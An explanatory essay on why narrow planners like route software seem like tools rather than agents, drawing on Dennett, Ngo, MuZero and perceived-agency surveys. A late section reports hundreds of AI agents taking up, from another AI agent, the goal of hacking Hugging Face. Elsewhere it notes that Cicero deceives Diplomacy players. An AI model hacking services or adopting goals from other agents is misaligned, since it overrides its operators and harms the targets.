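# What Makes a System Appear to Be an Agent

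## Planners that do not seem like agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the broadest sense, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard conception in philosophy explains action through intention, though some philosophers argue that beings incapable of intentional action can be agents too. Computer scientists use the word more freely, for systems that pursue goals by acting on their surroundings. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree, both with each other and among themselves, about what else an agent needs.

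Route planners make the dispute harder to settle. Google Maps takes an origin and a destination, predicts how long each road will take, searches for the best route, and searches again when conditions change. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, describes a driver who sets out for a doctor's appointment on a clear road. By combining live traffic with historical patterns, the software predicts that the driver would hit gridlock about thirty minutes into the drive, and it switches them to another route in time. Agents also anticipate obstacles and go around them, yet most people treat the program as a tool, closer to a printed map than to a taxi driver. This claim rests more on common observation than on surveys, but few people who use such software would dispute it. It is not obvious why people see the software this way.

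### Two roads and a closure

Suppose two roads lead from a house to a station. The northern road takes 12 minutes and the southern road takes 15, so the planner recommends the northern one. Then a closure forces a detour that adds 10 minutes to the northern road. That route now takes 22 minutes, so the planner switches to the southern road. Any delay of more than 3 minutes would have produced the same switch.

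Commercial software does this sum on a much larger map. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) represents a road network as a graph, in which each stretch of road is an arrow between two points, labelled with its current travel time. The recommended route is the path with the smallest total time. Traffic raises the times, and a fully closed road is given a very high one. In an example from Seattle, heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge makes a considerably longer drive along I-90 quicker. A continent's road network has hundreds of millions of arrows, far too many for a program to list every route, so a typical method works outward from the origin and keeps only the quickest route found so far to each junction.

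This is planning in the full sense of the word, because it involves comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted outcomes before choosing one. The graph is also a world model, an internal representation of how a system's surroundings respond to actions, since it records where each turn leads and how long it takes to get there. Estimating those travel times takes a good deal of engineering. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) reports that a neural network for predicting travel times cut bad arrival estimates by more than 40 per cent in cities like Sydney.

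The graph contains no reason for the trip and no action except taking a road, so the planner cannot telephone the station to ask whether the train is late, or suggest staying at home. Its scope (the range of situations, actions, outcomes and time spans that it can represent and affect) is tiny. A system that plans well in one limited domain like this is a narrow planner.

The graph leaves out the planner as well. If the software sends ten thousand drivers down the southern road, that road will slow down. To predict this, the planner would need a self-model, the part of a world model that represents the system itself and the effects of its behaviour. In Schild and colleagues' formulation, the travel times are fixed inputs, and no term represents the recommendation's effect on traffic.

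Google now offers a conversational assistant in the same app as its route search. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) announced that the assistant can find an open restaurant along a driver's route and put a chosen dish in the shopping cart, ready for the user to complete the order. It lists this among the assistant's "new agentic capabilities". A company's marketing is weak evidence about what an agent is, but Google applied the label to filling a cart, which takes rather little search, and it had offered route-finding for years before that.

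### How a game-playing program searches

Programs that play chess or Go search more deeply than a route planner, because an opponent answers every move. The program treats the current position as the root of a tree. Each legal move or reply is a branch to a new position, and the tree soon becomes too large to search in full. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that samples the tree instead, running 800 simulations for each search in a board game. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves that have looked strong so far, or that a trained neural network suggests, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network estimates how good that position is, and the program passes the estimate back up to every position along the way. Simulations visit promising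 branches more often. After the last simulation, the program selects its move according to how often it visited each one.

Earlier programs of this kind searched using built-in rules of the game, but MuZero learns a model to use in their place. One part of its network turns the board into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. A third uses the hidden state to predict which move to play next and the value of the position, which in a board game is in effect the predicted winner. The model is trained only to predict reward, value and next move, so the hidden state need not match the real board or even contain enough information to redraw it. With this model, MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules.

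So the world model of a superhuman planner can be very small. It doesn't represent the room, the opponent's reputation or temper, or the machine that runs the program. It can also be inaccurate within its own domain. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks and 20 more on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the learned model's reward predictions with the actual rewards. The predictions were less accurate the more a way of playing differed from the play that produced the training data, and this limited how much planning could improve on what the network had already learned. The network's suggestions partly compensate for this by steering the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. These were small tasks, and the errors may take another form in Go, but the result suggests that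 strong play is not enough to infer a rich model of the world.

### A pendulum, a thermostat, an ant and a person

A few comparisons cast doubt on the idea that planning makes a system look like an agent. If it did, better planners would look more like agents, and systems that do not plan would not look like agents at all.

Hardly anyone sees a pendulum as an agent, so it can serve as a baseline. When pushed to either side, it swings back and eventually comes to rest at its lowest point. Reaching the same end from many starting positions faintly resembles goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome, but gravity and friction explain all of the pendulum's motion.

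A thermostat also brings a room back to the same state after a disturbance, by sensing the temperature and switching the heating on or off, but it does this without predicting outcomes or comparing options. People disagree about whether it is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) summarises the scheme in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which sorts agents by sophistication. The thermostat is a simple reflex agent, the lowest grade, while a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time is a goal-based agent, two grades higher. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) tries to separate agents from mere programs by defining an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", a definition that includes thermostats. A contributor to the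 online discussion *Do we have a clear idea what we mean when I say agent?* says that a robot vacuum cleaner is not an agent, and neither is an air conditioner with a thermostat, even one that adjusts to whether people are likely to be at home.

People are undisputed agents, but their planning can look like the route planner's. Adlam and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet counts for −10 and the exercise counts for +5. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus scores better than −3, taking it is the rational choice. They concede that people seldom calculate like this, but the formula roughly describes many decisions. It also describes the route planner's choice between 22 minutes and 15, with minutes in place of values. It is therefore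 hard to find what separates the commuter from the route planner in the rule they use to choose.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured these impressions by showing 975 people in the United States short descriptions and pictures of 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects. Each person rated half of them, on a scale from 0 to 100, on how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Together, the two ratings measured perceived agency, the degree to which an observer takes a system to be an agent, whether or not it is one. A rock averaged 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. The two highest-scoring of the 14 AI systems both play games. Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates with and deceives other players in the board game Diplomacy, came first with 39.42, and AlphaZero came second.

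Planning ability therefore seems to affect how people rate machines relative to one another. The effect is limited, since all 14 systems, including AlphaZero, scored below an ant. This is despite one of the two questions being about making plans, and nobody thinks an ant can look ahead through 800 lines of play. Some of the scores are odd. Cicero's was statistically indistinguishable from a human toddler's, though the respondents presumably did not doubt that toddlers are agents. They were also judging from two-sentence descriptions, and the 26 did not include a route planner or a thermostat. Even so, the ant's lead over AlphaZero is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see agency wherever they see good planning.

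### Being an agent and seeming like one

Whether a route planner is an agent depends on the planner and on what the word "agent" requires. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to study whether it seems like an agent to observers. Whether that impression is evidence that the planner is an agent is a separate question. People often confuse these questions when they argue about machines, usually by treating a shared intuition ("nobody thinks Google Maps is an agent") as proof of what Google Maps is.

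A program that plans can look no more goal-directed than one that does not. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules each time, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically, so a spectator has no reason to call one more goal-directed than the other. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the program that calculates still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anybody. Shah treats attributing a goal to a system as predicting what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances, and here the prediction holds only for the program that calculates.

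The route planner does rather well on this test. If any road on its map is closed, even one that has never closed before, the goal of a short journey time correctly predicts what the planner will do. Its behaviour is goal-directed within its scope, yet it still seems like a tool. Goal-directedness and perceived agency therefore need to be measured separately, since a system can have a fair amount of one with little of the other.

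How much weight the impression deserves depends partly on where it comes from. Shah raises the possibility that people credit a system with goals when they have no better way of predicting it. In that case, the impression reflects the observer's ignorance and should fade once someone explains the mechanism. An argument by Sims (2019), included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, gives the impression more weight. Sims traces the mature concept of an agent to a "minimal mindreading mechanism", a disposition to treat agents as a distinct kind of entity, and holds that the concept inherits its reference from that mechanism. If so, the way a system strikes people has some bearing on what the word "agent" applies to, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the impression as an illusion. Neither argument makes the impression decisive, since a child can mistake a remote-controlled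 car for an agent.

There are three competing explanations for why a route planner does not seem like an agent. The first is that agency depends on how an observer explains behaviour. On this view, a system counts as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it (the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") is a good way to predict what it does, and people seldom need to do this for a route planner. The second is that narrow planners lack an essential ingredient of agency, such as goals of their own or a model of themselves. The third is that they lack only scope, so a route planner that could represent and affect enough of the world would seem like an agent without any new kind of mechanism.

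## The view that agency depends on how the observer explains behaviour

Someone who wants to predict what a machine will do next can examine its parts, look up what its designers built it to do, or ask what action would make sense given some goal. Dennett developed the idea of the intentional stance by comparing these three methods.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer. A player who knew the program could predict the computer's next move by working through the instructions by hand. Dennett calls this the design stance. It assumes that each part works as designed, and it doesn't require knowing what the parts are made of. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell at a glance when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

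Taking the physical stance means predicting the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, people could predict every move this way, but nobody could trace the effects of a keystroke through all the circuits to the printed reply. People mostly resort to this stance when something has gone wrong. Knowing the program, however well, doesn't let them predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

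By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. Dennett suggests that an opponent should take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational player. The opponent assumes that it has information about the board and goals such as checkmate and winning pieces, then works out which move would best serve those goals. If taking a knight would lose the machine a rook a few moves later, the opponent predicts that it will leave the knight alone. This requires no knowledge of the program, but it is riskier than the design stance because it assumes not only that the program works but that it plays well. A flaw in the code can cause a blunder that the opponent could not have predicted by thinking about chess.

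The intentional stance seldom lets an observer predict a chess computer's exact move. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimates that an observer can usually use it to rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave four out of forty. People can also switch stances at will. Someone might take the intentional stance while playing against the computer and the physical stance while repairing it, without contradiction.

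In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, because calling its states beliefs or something else doesn't change the predictions. Ten years later he went further and claimed that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in volume by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense. He was writing about belief, but people who work on AI have applied his account to agency. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, jbkjr (2021) proposes that researchers stop debating whether the systems they build will be agents and instead debate how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, given the information they have.

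### Why a route planner makes a weak impression

By Dennett's standard, the chess computer and the route planner both count as intentional systems. If the northern road closes, a driver who supposes that the planner "wants" a short journey and "knows" about the closure will correctly predict the switch to the southern road. Dennett applies this strategy even to thermostats, and to clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. Since the view counts the route planner as an intentional system, it must explain the planner's weak impression of agency by how little the strategy helps us predict what the planner does.

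Dennett calls the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer is a machine for playing chess, unlike any person or animal. Attributing goals to it does not help us predict what it does outside the game. Suppose somebody reaches for the plug when the computer is one move from checkmating its opponent. A human player who wanted to win would object, but the computer does nothing. We could not predict this from the goal of winning, because the computer has no information about plugs and no move that would protect one.

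In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go from its desires for food and safety, and the same desires also predict what it does in a field or a kitchen. The route planner's goal of a short journey predicts only its answers for places on its map. This difference fits the survey in which an ant scored above AlphaZero, though the survey asked people about planning and self-control, not about how they would predict an ant's behaviour.

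The design stance can also predict some systems as well as the intentional stance does. According to the 1971 paper, the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed and when predicting it from the other stances is impractical. Everyone who uses a route planner knows what it is for. "It shows the quickest route" describes its design and predicts the same behaviour as "it wants to get me there quickly". The corresponding description of a chess computer, "it plays good moves", is little use until someone works out which moves are good, which requires reasoning from the machine's side of the board. A driver doesn't need to work out the route planner's answer in this way, because the route is already on the screen.

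This last explanation, that the two machines seem different because people play against one and consult the other, is only partly convincing. An engineer who checks a route planner for errors has to work out which route it should have chosen, much as a chess player works out the machine's best move. If the explanation is right, the planner should seem more like an agent to the engineer than to the driver, and it is not obvious that it does.

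### How much is in the eye of the beholder

Dennett raises the objection that successful prediction may be too easy a test. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answers that the strategy adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

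That answer leads to a harder problem, because how much a strategy adds depends on what the observer could predict without it. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the objection, which imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. People would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers, and they would not need the intentional stance. The question is whether humans would then still be believers from the Martians' point of view.

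Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern even if they predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephoned an order for 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common.

*Real Patterns* makes the idea more exact with a picture of 900 dots. Listing whether each dot is black or white takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few flaws, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anybody can find it.

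He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell goes off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. In principle, a large enough arrangement of cells could play chess. An observer could predict its future perfectly by applying the rules, but would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which is more than 10<sup>17</sup> steps. An observer who recognised the arrangement as a chess player could make a good guess at the next move by thinking about the position. So an explanation in terms of goals can save an enormous amount of work even when the mechanism is fully known.

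Some of Dennett's readers put more weight on the observer than he does. Shah, summarising jbkjr's post, writes that humans may not look like agents to Martians who can predict their every move from physics. Dennett had tried to discourage this reading in 1981. He held that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. If agency is relative to the observer's best model, the route planner could be an agent for a puzzled passenger and only a mechanism for the engineer who maintains it. On Dennett's reading, the planner's behaviour has the same limited pattern whichever of them is observing it.

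### Agency as a failure to predict

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the bolder guess that agency, meaning the ability to act and choose, often just reflects an observer's failure to explain or predict what something does. On this view, something that seems agentic will seem mechanical once people understand its behaviour.

One example is computer-controlled game characters, which seem less like agents as a player learns to predict them. When a program misbehaves, its user may sense a hostile intelligence and swear at it, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug and starts debugging. A nurse told the author that nurses learn to treat difficult patients much as the programmer treats the code. A tornado can seem to hunt someone who keeps failing to predict its path.

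When a commenter asked whether this was the intentional stance, the author replied that it was similar, except that people are forced into it when they fail to predict something. The two views differ more than that reply suggests. In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a machine keeps the stance because it predicts the machine's moves, whereas in the post the impression of agency comes from failing to predict. Both can happen in one game, because the player may be unable to predict the moves from the machine's code but able to predict them fairly well from its goals. However, if nobody could predict a system by any method, the post's account implies that it would seem like an agent, while Dennett's gives no reason to treat it as one.

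Dice and the weather are systems of roughly this kind, and commenters pointed out that neither seems agentic to most people. The author had partly anticipated this objection. The claim concerns cases in which people can make no useful prediction at all, but someone who knows that a die is random can still predict that each face will come up about one time in six, and weather forecasts also give usable probabilities. This answers the objection but leaves another problem, because people can make useful predictions about many of the things that seem most like agents. For example, a beginner who faces a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win.

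Another commenter had written a simulation of a robot that hunts for particles of virtual food. This programmer knew exactly how the robot worked and could count on it to find the food, but still said it had a limited sort of agency. One programmer's opinion is not much evidence, and Shah, in a comment on jbkjr's post, expects programmers to anthropomorphise laptops less than laypeople do because they understand the mechanism better. Both observations would make sense if a system seems like an agent when attributing a goal to it makes its behaviour easier to predict, even for someone who knows the mechanism. The robot's path is easier to predict from the position of the food than from the code, while a laptop has no single goal that would simplify prediction in the same way.

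Two stories in the comments give the post only weak support, because the opponents who seemed predictable were also easier to beat. In the first, a player of the fighting game Brawl became so much better than his friends that he could routinely beat them by setting up a situation, waiting for the habitual reaction and punishing it. It felt like playing against the computer. Then the best player in the state beat him in the same way and told him, "you play like a robot, in a bad way." The programmer of the simulated robot argued that these players were predictably wrong, and doubted that an expert would say the same of someone whose moves were predictable because they were good. In the second story, a Go player found the program GnuGo easy to read when it played with a handicap and much less predictable without one, but the handicap also made it easier to beat.

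One commenter objected to the tornado example, arguing that a tornado would not keep following somebody by chance, so if it did, this would be evidence that something was steering it. The author answered that the person's own movements might be disturbing the air and changing the tornado's path. The commenter then argued that a bumper sticker follows its car and iron filings follow a magnet, but only a dog following its master expends energy to do so, and took this to be the mark of purpose. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is using energy from the push that displaced it, and so is a swinging pendulum. This criterion concerns the dog and the ball, not the person watching them, so accepting it means giving up the idea that agency depends on the observer.

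The route planner is a counterexample to the post's claim. Drivers consult it because they cannot predict its answer, and they cannot foresee when it will take them off a clear road to avoid gridlock ahead. Yet few conclude that the software has a mind of its own. One commenter's amendment fits this case better. The commenter suggested that the impression of agency comes from a feeling of not understanding, and drivers understand roughly why their routes change. Another suggested that the impression requires a mixture of pattern and unpredictability, in which a person's guesses do better than chance but are sometimes badly wrong. Psychologists have tested the effect of unpredictability in experiments, which are better evidence than a forum thread, but the counterexamples are enough to show that unpredictability alone does not make something seem like an agent.

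### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The problem of the lectern also has a mathematical form. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or course of events, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Decision theorists often represent a goal as a utility function and an agent as something that maximises it. Shah has argued that this description fits any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what a system did and 0 to every other history, then any system, even a pendulum or a rock, has maximised its utility.

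The usual answer, like Dennett's answer about the lectern, is that an explanation in terms of goals has to be simpler than a mechanical explanation of the same behaviour, or predict more. Suppose a car passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences of turns, so it takes 10 bits to specify the one that occurred. A utility function that assigns 1 to this sequence needs the same 10 bits, because it only restates the list of turns, and it doesn't predict the turn at the eleventh junction. The goal "get to the station as quickly as possible" is short, and someone with a map and the current travel times can use it to predict the turns from any starting point and after any closure. Some researchers have turned this comparison into a formal calculation.

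The answer works for the pendulum and the rock, but it doesn't provide a sharp boundary. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that only one of them has the right pattern. An observer who chooses between a rough explanation in terms of goals and a precise mechanical one faces the same trade-off.

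Whether attributing a goal to a system simplifies the explanation also depends on which mechanical explanation it is compared with. Saying that a route planner aims for a short journey is much simpler than describing its code, but no simpler than a one-line statement of what the software does. Most people know the one-line statement and have never seen the code, so they gain nothing by attributing a goal to the planner.

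### Knowing which goals to assume

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that the intentional stance helps with prediction only if the observer already knows which goals a system is likely to have. The goal is easy to identify in chess, because the rules define winning. Dennett's general rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For creatures on a distant planet, Dennett would work out which goals natural selection must have favoured in their environment.

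Ngo doubts that this applies to a neural network with a trillion parameters. Its developers know what they trained it to do, but a system can become good at a task without having that task as its goal. Ngo compares this to insects, whose instincts sustain complex societies that no insect is trying to build. An observer who inferred the network's goals from its training could therefore be wrong about what it would do in other situations.

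Shah made a related point in reply to jbkjr. Arguments about AI risk depend on how systems will behave in circumstances nobody has yet observed. If the intentional stance has predicted a system well so far, that alone is no reason to expect it to keep working. jbkjr answered that one could insist on a model of the system's goals that holds in new circumstances, but accepted that building such a model takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed.

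These objections don't apply to the route planner, because its goal is known. For other systems, facts about the inside can overturn an explanation that had worked well. Chris Leong, another commenter on jbkjr's post, gives the example of a metal ball that seems agentic because a magnet is moving it. An observer might predict its path quite well by supposing that it wants to reach a certain spot, and Dennett could say that the pattern is real but belongs to the ball and the person holding the magnet together. Leong concludes instead that successful prediction is only part of what people mean by agency. They also expect an agent to have internal goals, to be able to model what would happen if it acted differently, and to act on the result.

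## The view that narrow planners lack an essential ingredient

Leong's objection leads to a different kind of answer. If an agent needs internal goals, or a model of what would happen if it acted differently, then a route planner without them is not an agent, however well the intentional stance predicts its routes. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have proposed several such ingredients. One way to test each proposal is to look for undisputed agents that lack the ingredient. Another is to imagine adding it to a route planner and ask whether the planner would then seem like an agent.

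Some proposals fail because the route planner already has the proposed ingredient. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat merely reacts, because nothing inside it can evaluate alternatives and act on them with intentionality. A route planner compares alternatives at every request, so the ability to weigh options can't be what it lacks, unless "with intentionality" adds a further requirement.

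### Goals of its own

Many people would say that a route planner's goal belongs to its user. A driver types in the station and the planner finds a route there. If the driver then types in the airport, nothing in the planner keeps working toward the station.

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objectives, meaning what its designers or evolution shaped it to do well, from the goals the system itself wants to achieve. Ngo thinks AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, are probably like the social insects in that they can meet their design objectives without understanding what those objectives are or how their actions help. Likewise, a calculator doesn't want to answer arithmetic questions. On this view, a short journey is the route planner's design objective, but the planner has no goals.

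It is hard to say what essential ingredient a narrow planner lacks. In a definition that Ngo discusses, Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A route planner fits this definition, since its code adds up travel times and keeps the smallest total. It is less clear that humans do, because nobody can point to an explicit objective in a human brain. Ngo finds the definition promising but raises the same difficulty about brains, and also objects that it doesn't distinguish planners such as humans from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors.

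Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into goals, the capacity to act, situational awareness and planning, which offers a way to identify what a narrow planner lacks. Someone who wants a cup of tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, works out that getting tea means going downstairs, and has the hands and legs to do it. Different systems can supply these four parts, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas mention Google Maps as a source of planning for journeys. The driver chooses the destination and steers, while the software provides the route and most of the information about traffic, so together they have all four parts. An observer looking for an agent will therefore pick out the driver and may see the software as the driver's equipment.

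Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also discuss advisers with ulterior motives, whose own goals distort the plans they give to others. A route planner could show signs of this if it kept sending drivers past the branches of one restaurant chain. Its routes would serve a goal that no driver had given it, but drivers would probably blame the company that runs the software. A program can apparently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's without seeming to have that goal itself.

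A doctor treating a patient in a coma tries to do what the patient would have wanted, and a taxi driver goes where the passenger asks, and both are agents. However, doctors and taxi drivers also have goals of their own and can refuse, so machines are a better test. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger names the destination of a driverless car. But they rate such systems well above image classifiers in agency, because the car has to work out its own sub-goals and carry out the plan. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is a modest kind of agent if it learns a map of the room, checks the floor for dust and switches itself on when it finds some. They say the same of a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. Designers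 set the vacuum cleaner's goal, evolution set the larva's, and nobody chooses to feel hunger, so a goal that comes from outside can still belong to the system that has it.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "an old reflex" to say that software has no goals and that the operator has them all. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (language models set up to carry out tasks over many steps with tools, memory and little supervision) adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a person. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, whereas a driver whom a route planner sends down a farm track is more likely to ask what is wrong with the map.

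This difference may lie more in what the system does with a goal than in where the goal came from, since the person booking the flight and the driver both chose the destination. The AI agent has to turn "book me a flight" into smaller tasks, any of which can go wrong in a way that needs explaining. *Math for AI safety* compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, and a chess engine, which plans towards checkmate, with a human being, who chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. The route planner keeps its goal for one trip and never revises it. On this comparison, having goals of one's own is a matter of degree. People may also respond to behaviour that a machine seems to generate by itself, a related possibility that researchers have tested with a robot.

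### A model of itself

Ngo thinks a goal-directed system uses self-awareness, among other abilities, meaning that it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An advanced model of physics or language could represent a great deal without representing itself or its outputs. The chess computer that does nothing when somebody reaches for the plug lacks this self-awareness. To treat being unplugged as a threat to its winning position, it would have to represent itself as a machine that needs electricity.

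*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, proposes a related condition. It holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to build counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. Whether a route planner can do this depends on what counts as its actions. It predicts what would happen if the car took each road, but the driver makes the turns. The planner's own action is to recommend a route, and the software described by Schild and colleagues does not model the effects of its recommendations. A chess program would easily meet the condition because it predicts what follows from its own moves.

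Adding a small self-model to a route planner would not be difficult. Suppose ten thousand drivers want to reach the station. The northern road takes 22 minutes. The southern road takes 15 minutes when clear, plus one minute for every thousand of these drivers who use it. A planner that does not account for its own influence sends everyone south, where the journey then takes 25 minutes, longer than the northern road takes. A planner that predicts the effect of its advice can send 7,000 drivers south and 3,000 north, so that both journeys take 22 minutes if the northern road has room. This planner represents the effects of its own behaviour, but each driver still sees a coloured line on a screen, and it is hard to believe that the line would now seem to come from an agent.

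A defender of the self-model could reply that this planner represents how its advice affects traffic, but does not represent itself as something that exists and that people can switch off. That seems fair, but a planner with wide enough scope might develop a fuller self-model as a result, in which case the self-model would not be a separate ingredient.

The more serious difficulty is that some plausible agents don't have a self-model. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, take a bacterium swimming towards food as a standard example of an agent. It changes how its flagella rotate as the concentration of food changes, which on average carries it towards higher concentrations. They point out that although an observer sees it moving through space, the bacterium has access only to one quantity going up and down, and has no notion of its own movement. If it is an agent,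 then agency doesn't require a self-model, and anyone who denies that it is one needs a reason that doesn't also exclude a good many animals.

### The wasp and the cricket

For a long time, the digger wasp was the standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but lacks flexibility. World Wide Words' *Sphexish*, an entry on the adjective the wasp inspired, describes how the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her grubs, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to check that all is well, and comes out to drag it in. If someone moves the cricket a little way off while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again.

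The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that a wasp repeated this inspection of her burrow as many as forty times. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) describes how Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the anecdote famous as evidence that insects are rigid. A wasp that inspects her burrow before stocking it seems purposeful and cautious, but by the fortieth inspection she seems to be following a routine. Ngo calls systems "sphexish" if they lack flexibility, which Ngo defines as adapting plans as circumstances change instead of continuing the same pattern of behaviour.

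The evidence for the story is poor. Keijzer traced the experiments from Fabre to a 1985 study and found that the results had always been mixed. Endless repetition is not the normal outcome, and the specialist literature has many other examples of digger wasps adapting to circumstances. Cognitive scientists kept repeating the anecdote despite this.

Within its domain, the route planner is much more flexible than Fabre's wasp. If someone closes a road forty times, the planner finds the best remaining route each time, and it finds a different one whenever the traffic has changed. So even if every wasp behaved like the one in the story, this kind of flexibility would not be the ingredient the planner lacks. The planner cannot handle problems that are not on its map, such as a cancelled train, while even a wasp that is rigid with crickets also has to feed, dig and get away from birds. If the route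 planner lacks flexibility, it lacks it across different kinds of situation, which is close to saying that it lacks scope.

### Ngo's six traits

Self-awareness and flexibility belong to a list of six traits with which Ngo tries to say what it takes for a system to have goals of its own. The others are these:

- **Planning:** the system considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
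- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choice is sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time off.
- **Coherence:** all of it works towards the one plan that it judges best.

Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum and offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another, so it can fall short of full agency in many ways.

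Ngo comments briefly on three of the systems in the table below. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satellite navigator is somewhat consequentialist, because it redirects people according to congestion, and may have some of the other traits slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. The scores marked "Ngo" are based on these remarks, with the dog representing most animals. The unmarked scores are rough applications of Ngo's definitions, and others might reasonably score several differently.

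| Trait | Calculator | Route planner | Chess program | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None (Ngo) | None | None | Some (Ngo) |
| Planning | None (Ngo) | Strong, but only for routes | Strong, but only for moves | Slight |
| Consequentialism | None (Ngo) | Limited (Ngo) | Strong, but only for the result of the game | Some (Ngo) |
| Scale | None (Ngo) | One journey | One game | Its surroundings, over hours or days |
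| Coherence | None (Ngo) | Strong | Strong | Some (Ngo) |
| Flexibility | None (Ngo) | Strong on the map, none elsewhere | Strong on the board, none elsewhere | Moderate almost everywhere |

The route planner's unmarked scores are higher than Ngo's own assessment of it. Its coherence, for example, is hard to deny, but coherence is easy for a program with only one objective, because nothing conflicts with that objective. It is harder for a dog that wants both the sausage and its owner's approval.

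The chess program matches or beats the dog in planning, consequentialism and coherence, but most people would still pick the dog as the clearer agent. If the scores are roughly right, the dog's advantage must come from self-awareness, scale, flexibility or something Ngo left out. The dog's advantage in scale and flexibility is mostly breadth, since the chess program adapts better than any dog to chess positions.

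Ngo doesn't expect these traits to appear just because a system becomes more intelligent. They are capabilities that training has to develop, and Ngo can imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer without having any of them. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing without itself being very goal-directed. But Ngo also argues that humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, so it may be difficult to train a system to do intellectual work without making it more of an agent.

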